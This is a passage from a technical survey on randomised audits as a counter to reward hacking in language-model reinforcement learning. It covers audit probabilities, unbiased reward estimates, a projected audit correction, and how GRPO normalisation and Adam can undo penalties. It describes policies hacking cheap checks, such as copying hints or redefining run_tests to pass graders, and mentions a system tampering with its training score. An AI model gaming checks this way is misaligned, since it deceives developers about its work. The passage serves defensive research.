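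This affects how far above the break-even threshold a developer should set the audit probability. In Das and colleagues' model, the principal does best with a probability just above it. In the running example with c = −1, the threshold is 0.3, and at p = 0.305 a hack earns on average only 0.01 less than an honest attempt. Reducing hacking from 10% to 1% would then take about 9,500 steps, compared with about 240 at p = 0.5. For a policy that learns gradually, a wide margin is worth the extra audits.

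Lin and Chen show that a developer may be able to do better than U* by changing the audit rule over time, depending on the agent's learning algorithm. Some algorithms have a stronger property, no-swap-regret, which means the agent could not have gained by consistently replacing any one of its actions with another. Against such an agent, no strategy earns the principal appreciably more than U* in the long run. Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, lack this property and favour whichever action has the highest total of past rewards. In one example, the principal exploits an agent using such an algorithm by swapping the meaning of two signals halfway through, while the agent keeps acting on outdated totals.

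The one-parameter policy meets both conditions if updates are small and follow the exact average. Its hacking rate depends only on the running total of the reward differences, which is why 200 steps without audits exactly undo 300 steps with them. Its total regret grows only with the logarithm of T. With two actions, the no-swap-regret condition follows from the no-regret one, so heavy early auditing can't permanently stop this policy from hacking.

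For real training, the guarantee is much weaker. The regret bounds that Lin and Chen cite grow with the number of actions and signals, and a language model has far more possible outputs and prompts than training steps, so the bounds say nothing useful. Their other assumptions fare unevenly:

- Every action must be strictly best under some strategy of the principal. This fails when c = 0 on tasks that the policy can't solve, since an honest attempt there never earns more than a hack.
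- The principal's payoff must be bounded and must not jump when its own decision changes slightly. An audit problem with finite costs satisfies this.
- If the principal's decisions must meet a required average, that average can't be at an extreme. An average audit probability strictly between zero and one qualifies.
- The agent must have no private information. Hidden actions are allowed, so a hack that the developer can't see is not a problem in itself. But a model's internal state may carry information about whether its answer is correct, and the developer can't condition on that.

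*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) offers a different substitute for commitment: a decision-maker can lead by updating more slowly than the people who adapt to it. For example, if an email platform keeps a spam filter for months, spammers have time to find their best response, so the platform can choose the filter that works best after they adapt. If it retrains every few hours while spammers change tactics weekly, the spammers lead, because they can choose emails that will result in a new filter favourable to them. The paper proves that, in linear and logistic regression, both sides do at least as well when the people lead as when the decision-maker does.

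A developer who keeps an audit rule fixed for long enough leads in this sense, even without announcing the rule. The reverse case, in which the model changes more slowly than the audit rule, is harder to apply to training. It assumes that the model learns to anticipate the developer's reaction, but an ordinary policy update uses current rewards and doesn't account for how the audit rule will change in response.

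The theory supports changing audit rules slowly but doesn't give a safe interval between changes. Its main results assume no-regret agents, convex losses, unique best responses and widely separated update speeds. For agents that follow gradients, Zrnic and colleagues prove that a fixed interval between the platform's changes is enough if the squared gradient is always at least some constant fraction of the agent's remaining loss. The one-parameter policy violates this condition because, as hacking becomes rare, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to q but the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to q². The theorem also requires the best response to change smoothly with the rule, but here it jumps from always hacking to never hacking at the threshold.

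### People who learn penalties from experience

People don't always work out their best response either. In *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) repeatedly tempted 816 students and online participants to break rules. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines, even though the two policies had the same expected value.

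That is the opposite of what Becker's theory predicts for people who dislike risk. He explained similar patterns in crime data by supposing that offenders like risk, but learning from experience may be enough to explain them. With a 1% inspection rate, 82% of people who commit 20 violations are never penalized, so their own experience gives them no reason to stop. With a 10% rate, only 12% escape every time. Field evidence also suggests that being caught matters more than the size of the fine. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records for more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending by 70%, while higher fines added little.

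A policy also learns from penalties it has received, but that doesn't make frequent audits better for the same reason. Its average update is the same with p = 0.3 and c = −1 as with p = 0.1 and c = −5. The second scheme delivers that average less reliably in a short run. If the policy produces only ten hacks, the chance that none is caught, so that every hack keeps its full reward, is 3% under the first scheme and 35% under the second.

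### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues have the most direct test of Becker's reasoning in training. They say that a model is "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally makes it more probable, which is the sense used in the derivation above. In their game, the solver's push towards good answers is positive when

audit probability × (reward for a good verdict − reward for a bad verdict) > extra gain from misbehaving

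At the balance point, the audit probability equals the extra gain divided by the difference in rewards, so a harsher penalty lowers that probability. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that partly match this pattern. Inspectors inspect less when punishment is harsher, but offenders respond to the penalty more than the theory predicts.

Two gradient learners need not settle at the balance point. When most answers are good, training pushes the auditor to audit less. Bad answers then become worthwhile for the solver, which produces more of them. That makes audits worthwhile again, so the auditor audits more and the solver improves until the cycle restarts. Each side's gradient depends on the other's current strategy, so in a two-parameter version the pair circles the balance point, and steps of finite size tend to carry it outwards. *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists’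 Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* reports the same pattern in a simulation with fixed penalties, where violations and enforcement fluctuated periodically around a centre. They converged when penalties varied.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Their solver and auditor both start from the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver either writes a Python program or abstains, and the auditor either writes one test to expose a bug or abstains. In each of 80 cycles, a controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards by Thompson sampling, which favours sets that have scored well but continues to try uncertain ones. The solver trains with those rewards for 75 GRPO steps, and then the auditor does the same. The controller then scores the pair on held-out tasks, giving 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a caught error,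 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error.

The main measure is the share of all samples in which the solver attempts an answer and gets it wrong. On 200 held-out tasks with eight samples each, it began at 0.619.

| Training scheme | Final share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed default rewards for both models | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 for both models | 0.608 |
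| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

In the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor lost its incentive to audit and, midway through training, abstained 99.7% of the time. The default rewards gave the solver 0.1 for either an uncaught wrong answer or abstaining, so without audits a guess never earned less than abstaining. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge a random, hidden share of the answers that the auditor did not flag. This rule, which the coding experiment did not use, would set a minimum audit probability that the auditor's training could not remove.

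The adaptive result is less clear than it appears in the table. Agarwal and colleagues trained each scheme only once. Some of the controller's reward sets gave up to 0.55 for abstaining, compared with at most 0.1 in the fixed schemes, and no comparison run switched between the sets at random. The controller's final estimates for all eight sets barely differed, ranging from 0.260 to 0.278. The improvement might therefore come from higher rewards for abstaining or from variety in the rewards, with the controller's choices adding little. The frequency of the changes did seem to matter. With nearly the same total training, 40 longer blocks gave a better final result than 80 or 160 shorter ones. This fits the advice to change rules slowly, though it is also based on single runs.

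Much of the reduction came from abstention. In a separate solver-only run, a reward of 0.1 for abstaining made the solver abstain on 97.5% of samples. The adaptive solver was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the tasks where it would have abstained and on 58% of tasks overall. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the adaptive solver gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer tasks than that solver, and it scored below the untrained model on the researchers' own scale because it abstained so often.

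This shows a limit of treating a model as a rational offender, because a taxpayer can always report the truth but a solver can't always write a correct program. When a task is beyond the solver's ability, a penalty for wrong answers discourages it from trying. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer values abstention. The LiveCodeBench result suggests that a value chosen for one set of tasks may not suit another.

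A rational offender would also comply less when a weaker inspector took over. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different points in training, with their parameters fixed. With the untrained auditor, the original solver scored −0.053 and the final solver scored 0.176. The final solver could not respond to the change of auditor, because its prompt contained nothing about the auditor and its training had ended.

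## Random subsampling as an unbiased estimate of reward

A developer who audits 5% of outputs has the true result for those outputs and only the cheap check's result for the rest. If the 5% were chosen at random, a simple formula from survey sampling combines the two sets of results into an estimate of the true reward that is right on average. The formula requires no assumptions about how a policy responds to audits, so it holds whether or not a policy behaves like a taxpayer.

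### Why the cheap check's verdicts are not enough

Moya and colleagues prove their claim that a training record can't expose hacks by comparing two imaginary worlds.

1. Take any rule that labels some passing outputs correct and the others hacks. Write a second rule that swaps the two labels on every passing output. Both rules fit every verdict the cheap check has ever given.
2. Training uses neither rule. With the same random numbers, it therefore produces the same record in a world where the first rule is true as in a world where the second is.
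3. A monitor that reads only the record must label a given passing output the same way in both worlds. It is right in one and wrong in the other, so its chance of error is at least 50% in one of them.
4. For the same reason, any adjustment computed from the record that makes hacks rarer in the first world makes correct outputs rarer in the second.

As one of the precautions in step 4, developers often penalise a policy for drifting from a reference policy, and measure the drift by the KL divergence. Moya and colleagues show that such a penalty keeps the hacking rate within √(K/2) of the reference policy's rate, where K is the divergence. With K = 0.02, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. This helps if the reference policy rarely hacks, but the penalty doesn't reduce hacking.

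*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a manager who compares customer-service systems using a language-model judge. For any procedure that never asks a human, two situations exist with identical judge scores but different best systems. In at least one of them, the procedure picks the wrong system half the time or more.

An audit rules out every labelling that is inconsistent with its result, but it settles only the label of the audited output. To draw conclusions about the other 95% of outputs, the developer needs some link between them and the audited ones. Choosing which outputs to audit at random provides that link.

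### What an unaudited output earns

Let s be an output's cheap score (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), t the score the expensive evaluation would give it, and p its audit probability. Audited outputs receive a reward of t, and the developer has to decide how to handle the rest.

One option is to give unaudited outputs a reward of zero. An output with true reward t and audit probability p then receives p × t on average. If p is the same for every output, the expected update has the right direction but is scaled by p. If p varies, training also favours outputs that are more likely to be audited.

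Another option is to leave unaudited outputs out of the update. The developer then estimates the average of t among audited outputs, which equals the overall average if p is uniform. But Ao and colleagues prove that the audited average can stay wrong even with unlimited audits if the auditor picks cases by their cheap scores. Suppose a judge flags a fifth of outputs as doubtful, and 40% of the flagged outputs and 65% of the rest are correct, so the true rate is 60%. If half of all audits go to the flagged outputs, the audited average settles at 52.5%.

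In the scheme that Li and colleagues study, unaudited outputs keep the reward s from the cheap evaluation. If a caught hack earns zero, the average reward is (1 − p)s + pt, so s gets 95% of the weight when the audit probability p is 0.05. The table shows the averages at that probability, and one more row where a caught hack earns −19.

| Treatment of unaudited outputs | Average reward of a hack | Average reward of a correct output |
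|---|---|---|
| Earn zero | 0 | 0.05 |
| Left out of the update (average over audited outputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the cheap reward, caught hacks earn 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Keep the cheap reward, caught hacks earn −19 | 0 | 1 |

### Dividing by the audit probability

The first option only needs rescaling. If each output has a 5% chance of an audit, each audited output can stand for twenty. Let a be 1 for an audited output and 0 for any other. The estimated average over N outputs is

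(1/N) × sum of (a/p) × t

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and the division by p inverse-probability weighting. It ignores the cheap scores, although they are usually right. The corrected estimate starts from them and uses the audits only to measure their errors:

(1/N) × sum of [ s + (a/p) × (t − s) ]

Both are unbiased, which means that they equal the true average if one averages over all the ways the lottery could have come out. The proof for the corrected form takes two lines:

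average of a = p, whatever s and t are

average of [ s + (a/p)(t − s) ] = s + (p/p)(t − s) = t

Setting s to zero gives the proof for the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Ao and colleagues use the corrected form for their service systems, where a judge call costs about a cent and a human review costs about 20 cents.

A caught hack has s = 1 and t = 0, so this formula gives it a reward of 1 − 1/p, which is the −19 in the table when p = 0.05. The unbiased correction value is therefore c = 1 − 1/p. The reflected penalty, c = −1, is unbiased only when the developer audits half of all outputs.

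Stopping hacks takes a smaller penalty than making the estimate unbiased. In the running example, hacking shrinks when the expected penalty p(1 − c) exceeds 0.6, whereas an unbiased estimate requires it to equal 1. At p = 0.05, c = −12 would be enough. But with the unbiased value, the developer doesn't need to know how often honest attempts succeed, because an expected penalty of 1 exceeds the gain from hacking on every task the policy can solve at all.

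The proof relies on three conditions:

- **The developer knows p.** Suppose the training code draws 5% of outputs for audit, but a fifth of the audits crash at random. The real audit probability is 4%, and dividing by 5% removes only 80% of the cheap check's error.
- **p is above zero everywhere.** If some kind of output never gets an audit, no weight can make up for it, as happens on one side of a cutoff rule. The only safe exception is a kind of output on which the cheap check never errs.
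- **Selection doesn't depend on the unseen result.** The audit probability may depend on anything that the developer can see and record beforehand, including the cheap score. It must not depend on t in any other way. If users report bad outputs and every report triggers an audit, bad outputs are over-represented by an unknown amount. Crashes cause the same problem if broken programs crash the test sandbox more often than working ones.

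A further requirement is that audits give the right answer. If they don't, the estimate is unbiased for the auditor's average verdict, mistakes included.

### A worked example

A policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct. The cheap check is wrong on 100 of them. Each output has a 5% chance of being audited, so the developer expects to pay for 50 audits.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one draw. For an output with audit probability p, the variance of a/p is (1 − p)/p, which is 19 here. The squared standard error of an estimate is 19/N² times the sum of squares of the quantities it reweights. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate reweights the 600 correct outputs, so its standard error is √(19 × 600)/1,000 = 0.107. The corrected estimate reweights the 100 errors, so its standard error is √(19 × 100)/1,000 = 0.044. The developer would need about 240 audits to get the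 same precision from Horvitz–Thompson.

A check whose errors were all false passes would give 70% without any audits. That is off by 0.10, about the typical error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Using fifty audits for that estimate is therefore hardly better than using none, while using them for the corrected estimate cuts the error by more than half.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is noisy partly because the number of audits varies. If all 1,000 outputs were correct and the lottery picked 60, the estimate would be 1.2 instead of 1. Drawing exactly 50 outputs removes this source of noise. The standard errors become 0.068 and, if all errors are false passes, 0.041.

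The corrected estimate is less noisy than Horvitz–Thompson only while the check's errors are rarer than correct outputs, so using the check's score adds noise when the policy has learned to exploit it. In the running example, a policy that hacks 90% of the time passes the check 94% of the time but solves only 4% of tasks. For 1,000 of its outputs, the standard error is 0.131 for the corrected estimate and 0.028 for Horvitz–Thompson.

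A better starting guess solves this. Ao and colleagues allow the developer to replace s with any prediction of t fitted to earlier audits. If those audits show that only about 4% of passing outputs are correct, the prediction for a pass is 0.04 instead of 1, and the standard error falls to 0.027. A poor prediction adds noise, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the developer chooses the prediction before drawing the audit sample.

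### Where to spend the audits

Uniform audits are simple, but the developer may know in advance that the cheap check is less reliable on some outputs. Let e be the root mean squared error of the cheap score for a given kind of output. For scores of 0 and 1, e is the square root of the error rate. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the audit rule, the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to the sum of e²/p, where p is the audit probability. If one audit costs b, the expected cost is the sum of b × p.

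Raising p slightly reduces the first sum by e²/p² and increases the second by b. At the optimum, an extra dollar must buy the same reduction everywhere, so e²/(p² × b) is the same for all outputs, and

p is proportional to e / √b

with a maximum of 1. Ao and colleagues derive the version for equal costs, in their case for comparing two systems. There, e refers to the difference between the two systems' errors.

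Suppose the 100 errors in the worked example are unevenly spread, so that the check is wrong on 2.5% of 800 routine outputs and on 40% of 200 unusual ones. The error rate is sixteen times as high for unusual outputs, so their audit probability should be four times as high. With 50 audits, the probabilities are 3.1% for routine outputs and 12.5% for unusual ones, or 25 audits in each group. The standard error falls from 0.044 under uniform auditing to 0.034, which uniform auditing would need 78 audits to match. If an unusual output took four times as long to audit, its audit probability should be only twice that of a routine one.

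The rule never audits outputs on which the cheap check appears to make no errors, so if it does make errors there, no audit will reveal them. Ao and colleagues therefore set a minimum for p, which they compare to the capacity that service teams reserve for reviewing apparently easy cases.

### From an average to an update

Estimating how often a policy succeeds is a different task from training it on the estimate, but random subsampling can be unbiased for both. The policy gradient multiplies each output's reward by the direction that would make that output more probable, and this direction does not depend on whether the lottery picks the output. So if the corrected reward equals the true reward t on average, the update computed from it equals, on average, the update that true rewards would have produced.

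Training can tolerate more noise than measurement can, because its result depends on the sum of many updates. In a step with 256 outputs and 13 audits, at the error rate of the worked example, the audits alone give the average reward a standard error of 0.086, which makes it a poor measurement. But each step draws new audits, so the errors partly cancel across steps if the steps are small.

Each training update changes the policy's mix of outputs, so audits from before the update describe the old mix. Pooling the audits from 40 steps gives a more precise average, but that average covers 40 different policies rather than the current one.

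The best allocation of audits also changes. An error in one output's reward affects the update in proportion to the length of that output's gradient, ∇ log π. To minimise the noise in the update, p should therefore be proportional to e × ‖∇ log π‖ / √b. Auditing an unreliable verdict does little to reduce this noise if the output barely moves the parameters.

All this assumes that the training code uses the rewards unmodified. If the code divides them by a group's standard deviation, the update can be biased. A correct average also doesn't guarantee safety, because a rare failure can do severe harm without changing the average much.

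### The human in the counterfactual loop

Researchers proposed random checks for overseeing AI systems well before the current work on hacks. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, called his version a human in the counterfactual loop. Each time the system needs human feedback, it chooses at random whether to consult a person, and does so perhaps once in 100,000 decisions. The person's answer may arrive long after the decision. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say.

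The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* credits Christiano with the idea and restates it in machine learning terms. After the system answers, a random draw decides whether the case becomes training data. If the system can't predict the draw, the cases that train it can't differ noticeably from the cases that don't. This is the condition that selection must not depend on the unseen result, plus a second condition that the system must not know the selection.

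Christiano's system and the corrected estimate use the same random labels differently. His system learns a predictor from them and relies on it for every unlabelled case, so any error in the predictor directly affects the decision. The corrected estimate would replace s with the predictor and use fresh labels to cancel the predictor's average error. This removes the bias but adds noise. At one label per 100,000 cases, each label would carry a weight of 100,000, so a developer labelling at such rates has to trust the predictor.

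The post and its comments also list problems that random selection doesn't solve. The system may do badly on a new kind of input until enough labels arrive. If several such systems publish predictions about the same event, one system's prediction can influence the outcome that later serves as another's label. Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the training score, so a capable system might tamper with it. A participant in the discussion that followed pointed out that as long as neither can tamper, a system that aims for accurate predictions behaves identically to one that aims for a good recorded score. Random audits measure only behaviour that occurs, so they can't distinguish the two systems until tampering becomes possible.

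### Randomised human audits of agents

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) contains the most complete recent design, though it is for evaluation rather than training. It covers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a sequence of actions. Evaluators often measure a judge's two error rates once, on a human-labelled sample, and use them to correct every agent's score.

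This goes wrong if the judge's errors depend on what an agent does. Ameur and colleagues warn of this, citing an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that graded web agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes on the shortest third of runs, but 18–48% on the longest third. An agent that succeeds slowly would therefore get a lower score than it deserves.

The design has these steps:

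1. Fix the set of tasks and draw a pilot group of runs. People audit a random part of it, with known probabilities.
2. Use the pilot audits to estimate m, the chance that a run succeeded given its features and the judge's verdict.
3. Audit the remaining runs with probability proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is the root mean squared error of such a prediction. It peaks at m = 0.5. A floor keeps every probability above zero.
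4. Compute the corrected estimate with m as the starting guess. The model that predicts a run's result must never have seen that run's own label.

Ameur and colleagues ran this test 250 times on four partly simulated agents. The usual correction, which uses two fixed error rates, was biased by up to 0.245 for one agent and never ranked the agents correctly, even with the exact error rates for the calibration sample. With random audits, the bias was below 0.003 for every agent. In a separate test, they sorted runs into 48 types by length, task and number of tool calls. Auditing a random 12% of the runs gave an average error of about 0.02, compared with 0.077 when they estimated the judge's error rates for each type using 4,800 calibration labels.

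Targeting the audits improved the estimates only slightly. The average error on the four agents was 0.023 with uniform audits and 0.021 with the allocation rule. In another simulation, uniform auditing had only 7.7% more variance than the best possible allocation. The gain depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread, and in these tests they were apparently spread too evenly for targeting to help much.

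Adding more cheap judges doesn't replace the audits. In principle, one can estimate three judges' error rates from their disagreements, but only if their mistakes are independent. When Ameur and colleagues made simulated judges' mistakes more alike, the average error of these estimates rose from 0.009 to 0.034. With human audits of a random 10% of runs, the average error stayed below 0.01.

The design also accounts for people who check results as they arrive and stop when they like them. Ordinary 95% intervals assume a single look. When Ameur and colleagues checked them after each of 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of simulations. The wider intervals they propose, which are meant to remain valid at every look, contained the true rate throughout in 99.5%. This guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't change, so it covers a finished model but not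 a policy in training, whose true rate changes with every update. It therefore doesn't protect a developer who watches audit results during training and stops once hacking looks low.

### Removing hacks from the update

Moya and colleagues use random audits in training itself. Passing outputs are either correct or hacks, so the direction that makes correct outputs more probable is

gradient of correct outputs = gradient of passing − gradient of hacks

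The cheap check gives an estimate, g, of the first term on the right. To estimate the second, the researchers take each hack caught by an audit and divide its ∇ log π by its audit probability. They then sum the results and divide by the number of outputs in the batch, audited or not. This estimate, h, is unbiased by the same argument as before. Training on g − h is the same, on average, as training on the corrected reward.

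Their own method adds another step. Hacks and correct outputs share parameters, so pushing hacks down may also push correct outputs down. To avoid this, the researchers remove from h the part that points along g:

v = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g

The method, called projected audit correction, then subtracts v from the ordinary update. Because v is at right angles to g, subtracting it leaves the overall pass rate unchanged to first order, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct outputs.

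#### What the correction has to overcome

Ordinary reward may push towards hacks at the same time. Moya and colleagues split this push into two parts, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias comes from the reward that hacks receive. It is never negative, and it grows with the share of passing outputs that are hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself. Leakage, which can be positive or negative, measures whether the direction that favours correct outputs over failures also favours hacks over correct outputs.

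In a simulation with eight prompts and exact gradients, leakage was −1 at the start and hack bias was four times the hacked share, so the two balanced at a hacked share of 25%. Consistent with this, correct outputs became steadily more common when the hacked share started at 10%. When it started at 30%, they became more common and then rarer, and when it started at 50%, they declined throughout. The balance point depends on how the outputs relate to one another inside the model, so 25% is not a general threshold.

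The main theorem says that the correction makes hacks rarer and correct outputs more common whenever it outweighs the push towards hacks. It also limits the hacked share over time. If λ is the strength of the correction, κ a lower bound on how effective it is, and D an upper bound on the push, then after time t

hacked share ≤ e^(−λκt) × initial share + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

The first term fades. The second doesn't, so persistent pressure can leave some hacking in place, though less of it under a stronger correction.

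The assumptions are demanding. Training must follow exact gradients in continuous time, and the cheap check must stay the same and never fail a correct output. The policy must keep producing both hacks and correct outputs, and the correction must stay effective throughout. Audits must be right and must cover every hack the policy produces. Random audits with inverse-probability weighting relax the coverage assumption, but only on average and for one step at a time. A single batch can still produce a correction that makes hacks more common.

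#### The language-model experiment

To see what happens without exact gradients, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The quick check covers only the last pair of the answer. Each prompt also contains a hint that has the correct last pair but at least one wrong digit elsewhere, so a model that copies the hint passes the check without solving the task.

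The researchers first taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and failures. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 outputs each, with and without audits of the passing outputs. The table gives averages over five random seeds on test prompts.

| Training | Share of passing outputs audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
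| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With GRPO alone, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time but was almost always wrong. With the projected correction, using a quarter of the audits (72 per run instead of 293) worked nearly as well as using all of them. The projection didn't improve the final result, but it sped up learning with full audits. After five rounds, 85.0% of outputs were correct with it and 65.6% without it.

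The task suits sparse audits because it has a single hack, which works on every prompt and made up more than half of passing outputs at the start. Each audit therefore had a good chance of catching the hack, and each catch counted against every other instance of it. If hacks had made up 1% of passing outputs, 72 audits would have found fewer than one on average. Scattered bugs like those in Zhang's programs would also provide much less information for the correction.

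The experiment doesn't test the unbiased estimate, either. Before subtracting the correction, the researchers rescale it to the length of the optimiser's step, or to a fixed minimum if that step is very small. Within a run, every caught hack has the same audit probability, so dividing by it makes the correction longer without changing its direction, and the rescaling removes the added length. The runs with a quarter of the audits would therefore have given the same results without inverse-probability weighting. They are evidence that a random sample of hacks can give the update a useful direction, but a correction that kept its unbiased size, and the noise that comes with it, might perform differently.

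## When unbiased rewards do not give unbiased or useful updates

Before a reward changes the policy, training code subtracts the group's mean, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, limits the length of the gradient, and passes it to an optimiser that rescales it again. Subtracting the mean keeps an unbiased reward unbiased, but the later steps can bias the update, so a correction that is right on average may end up too weak or even reversed.

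### One group, with and without the division

A centred advantage (reward minus group mean) is a sum of the group's rewards with fixed weights. For a fixed batch of outputs, its average over the random choice of which outputs to audit therefore equals the advantage computed from the average rewards. Li and colleagues use this to prove that inverse-probability weighting has the same expected raw gradient (before clipping and the optimiser) as a full audit when advantages are centred but not rescaled.

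Their worked example is a group of eight outputs, four hacks and four failures, where each hack has a 28% chance of an audit. In the units of the running example, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The developer wants the average hack to earn −1, as it would under a full audit with the reflected penalty. A caught hack must then lose 2/0.28 = 7.14, which leaves it at −6.14. (The original rewards are all 0.2 higher, which changes no advantage.)

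Li and colleagues measure the push on hacks by adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by the group size. For the one-parameter policy, this equals the group's push on θ. The table gives the push for each number of hacks the lottery may catch.

| Hacks caught | Probability | Push, centred only | Push, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.468 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.083 |
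| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.212 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.330 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −1.54 | −0.468 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |

A full audit gives −0.25 without the division and −0.468 with it. Inverse-probability weighting matches the full audit without the division, but with the division it gives +0.016, a tiny push towards hacking rather than away from it.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation fails because a large penalty also increases that standard deviation. When the lottery catches one hack, the standard deviation rises from 0.53 to 2.38, so the caught hack's advantage is −2.42 instead of −5.75. Each of the three uncaught hacks still gets +0.59. Li and colleagues prove that no normalised advantage in a group of K outputs can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for a group of eight. This bound limits any audit design that relies on rare but very large corrections, while the groups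 where the audit catches nothing still reinforce hacking at full strength.

Ordinary GRPO mostly avoids this problem because its rewards take only two values. All passes in a group share one advantage and all failures share another, so dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the expected direction of the update for each prompt. *GradAlign* (2026) shows with a three-action example that this no longer holds once rewards take more than two values. With groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference. A penalty below the reward for failure adds a third value. In a group with one hack and one failure, the audit probability must then exceed one half before the average update discourages the hack, and a larger penalty doesn't lower this threshold.

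The same threshold appears in larger groups if one lottery draw decides for the whole group. In *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, Gupta (2026) studied a policy with two actions, one of which has a random reward that all its copies in a group share. When the other action has a constant reward, the expected normalised update follows the probability that the random reward is higher minus the probability that it is lower. This can have the opposite sign to the difference in average reward. Suppose the developer audits the example group as a whole with probability 0.28. The hacks then score higher than the failures 72% of the time and lower 28% of the time, so the push is (0.72 − 0.28) × 0.468 = +0.206, regardless of the penalty's size.

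Auditing outputs separately lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. Even if the penalty in the example group grows without limit, the average push turns negative only when p exceeds about 25%. Without the division, a large enough penalty would make the average push negative at any p above zero.

Other work finds similar distortions in trained models. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that the division makes models overconfident when they predict random outcomes, while centred advantages leave them calibrated. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a bonus for diverse answers should lead training to a predictable mix of two answers. In calculations, the division shifted this mix by up to 0.19, and two trained 9-billion-parameter policies ended within 0.01 of the shifted values. Neither experiment involves audits, but both suggest the bias can persist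 through training.

### Clipping and adaptive optimisers

Gradient clipping shortens a gradient whenever its length exceeds a cap. It keeps the direction of each step but changes the step's weight relative to the others. Suppose no hack is caught in nine steps out of ten, and each of those steps pushes the model towards hacking with a strength of 0.5. In the tenth step a hack is caught, and the push is away from hacking with a strength of 9.5. The average push is −0.5, which is away from hacking. A cap of 1 reduces the tenth push to −1, so the average becomes +0.35, which is towards hacking.

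GRPO also clips changes in token probabilities. Once a token's probability has moved by, say, 20% in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to further updates on the same batch. Clipping therefore matters only if the developer takes several updates per batch, and it limits how much a huge penalty can add in the later updates.

The optimiser causes a less obvious problem. Language-model training commonly uses a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Its step is roughly

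step = −(learning rate) × m / √v

for a loss that training tries to reduce. A rare, large gradient raises m, but it raises √v as well, so Adam can give it less weight than its size would justify. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best solution for this reason.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) gives a version with random gradients, which is closer to an audit lottery. The gradient is slightly above 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Its average is positive, but for suitable values Adam's average normalised direction is negative, so the parameter drifts the wrong way. Caught hacks would correspond to the rare gradient and uncaught hacks to the frequent one.

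*Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) contains counterexamples in which increasing the batch size fails to restore convergence. But these are constructed problems, and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) finds that failure depends on how Adam's settings match the problem. For settings like those of Li and colleagues, there is always some problem on which Adam ends at the wrong point, but this doesn't show whether audits create such a problem. If every batch contains several caught hacks, v changes little from step to step, and dividing by a nearly constant number does little harm. Li and colleagues tried to measure Adam's contribution in a single step, but their estimates were too noisy to compare.

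### Two environments with a known loophole

Li and colleagues ran their training experiments in two environments, each with a loophole that the policy had already begun to exploit.

Wong, Engels and Nanda introduced the LeetCode environment in their workshop paper *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, alongside a medical chat environment and a biography-writing one. Each prompt is a programming problem, and the grader calls a function named run_tests to check the answer. If the answer defines its own function of that name, the grader runs that function instead, so a policy can pass by writing tests that check nothing. An output counts as a hack if it passes only in this way and fails the problem's real test suite, which serves as the expensive evaluation. An output that replaces the tests but would also have passed the real ones counts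 as correct, and rewarding such outputs sustains the policy's tendency to replace tests.

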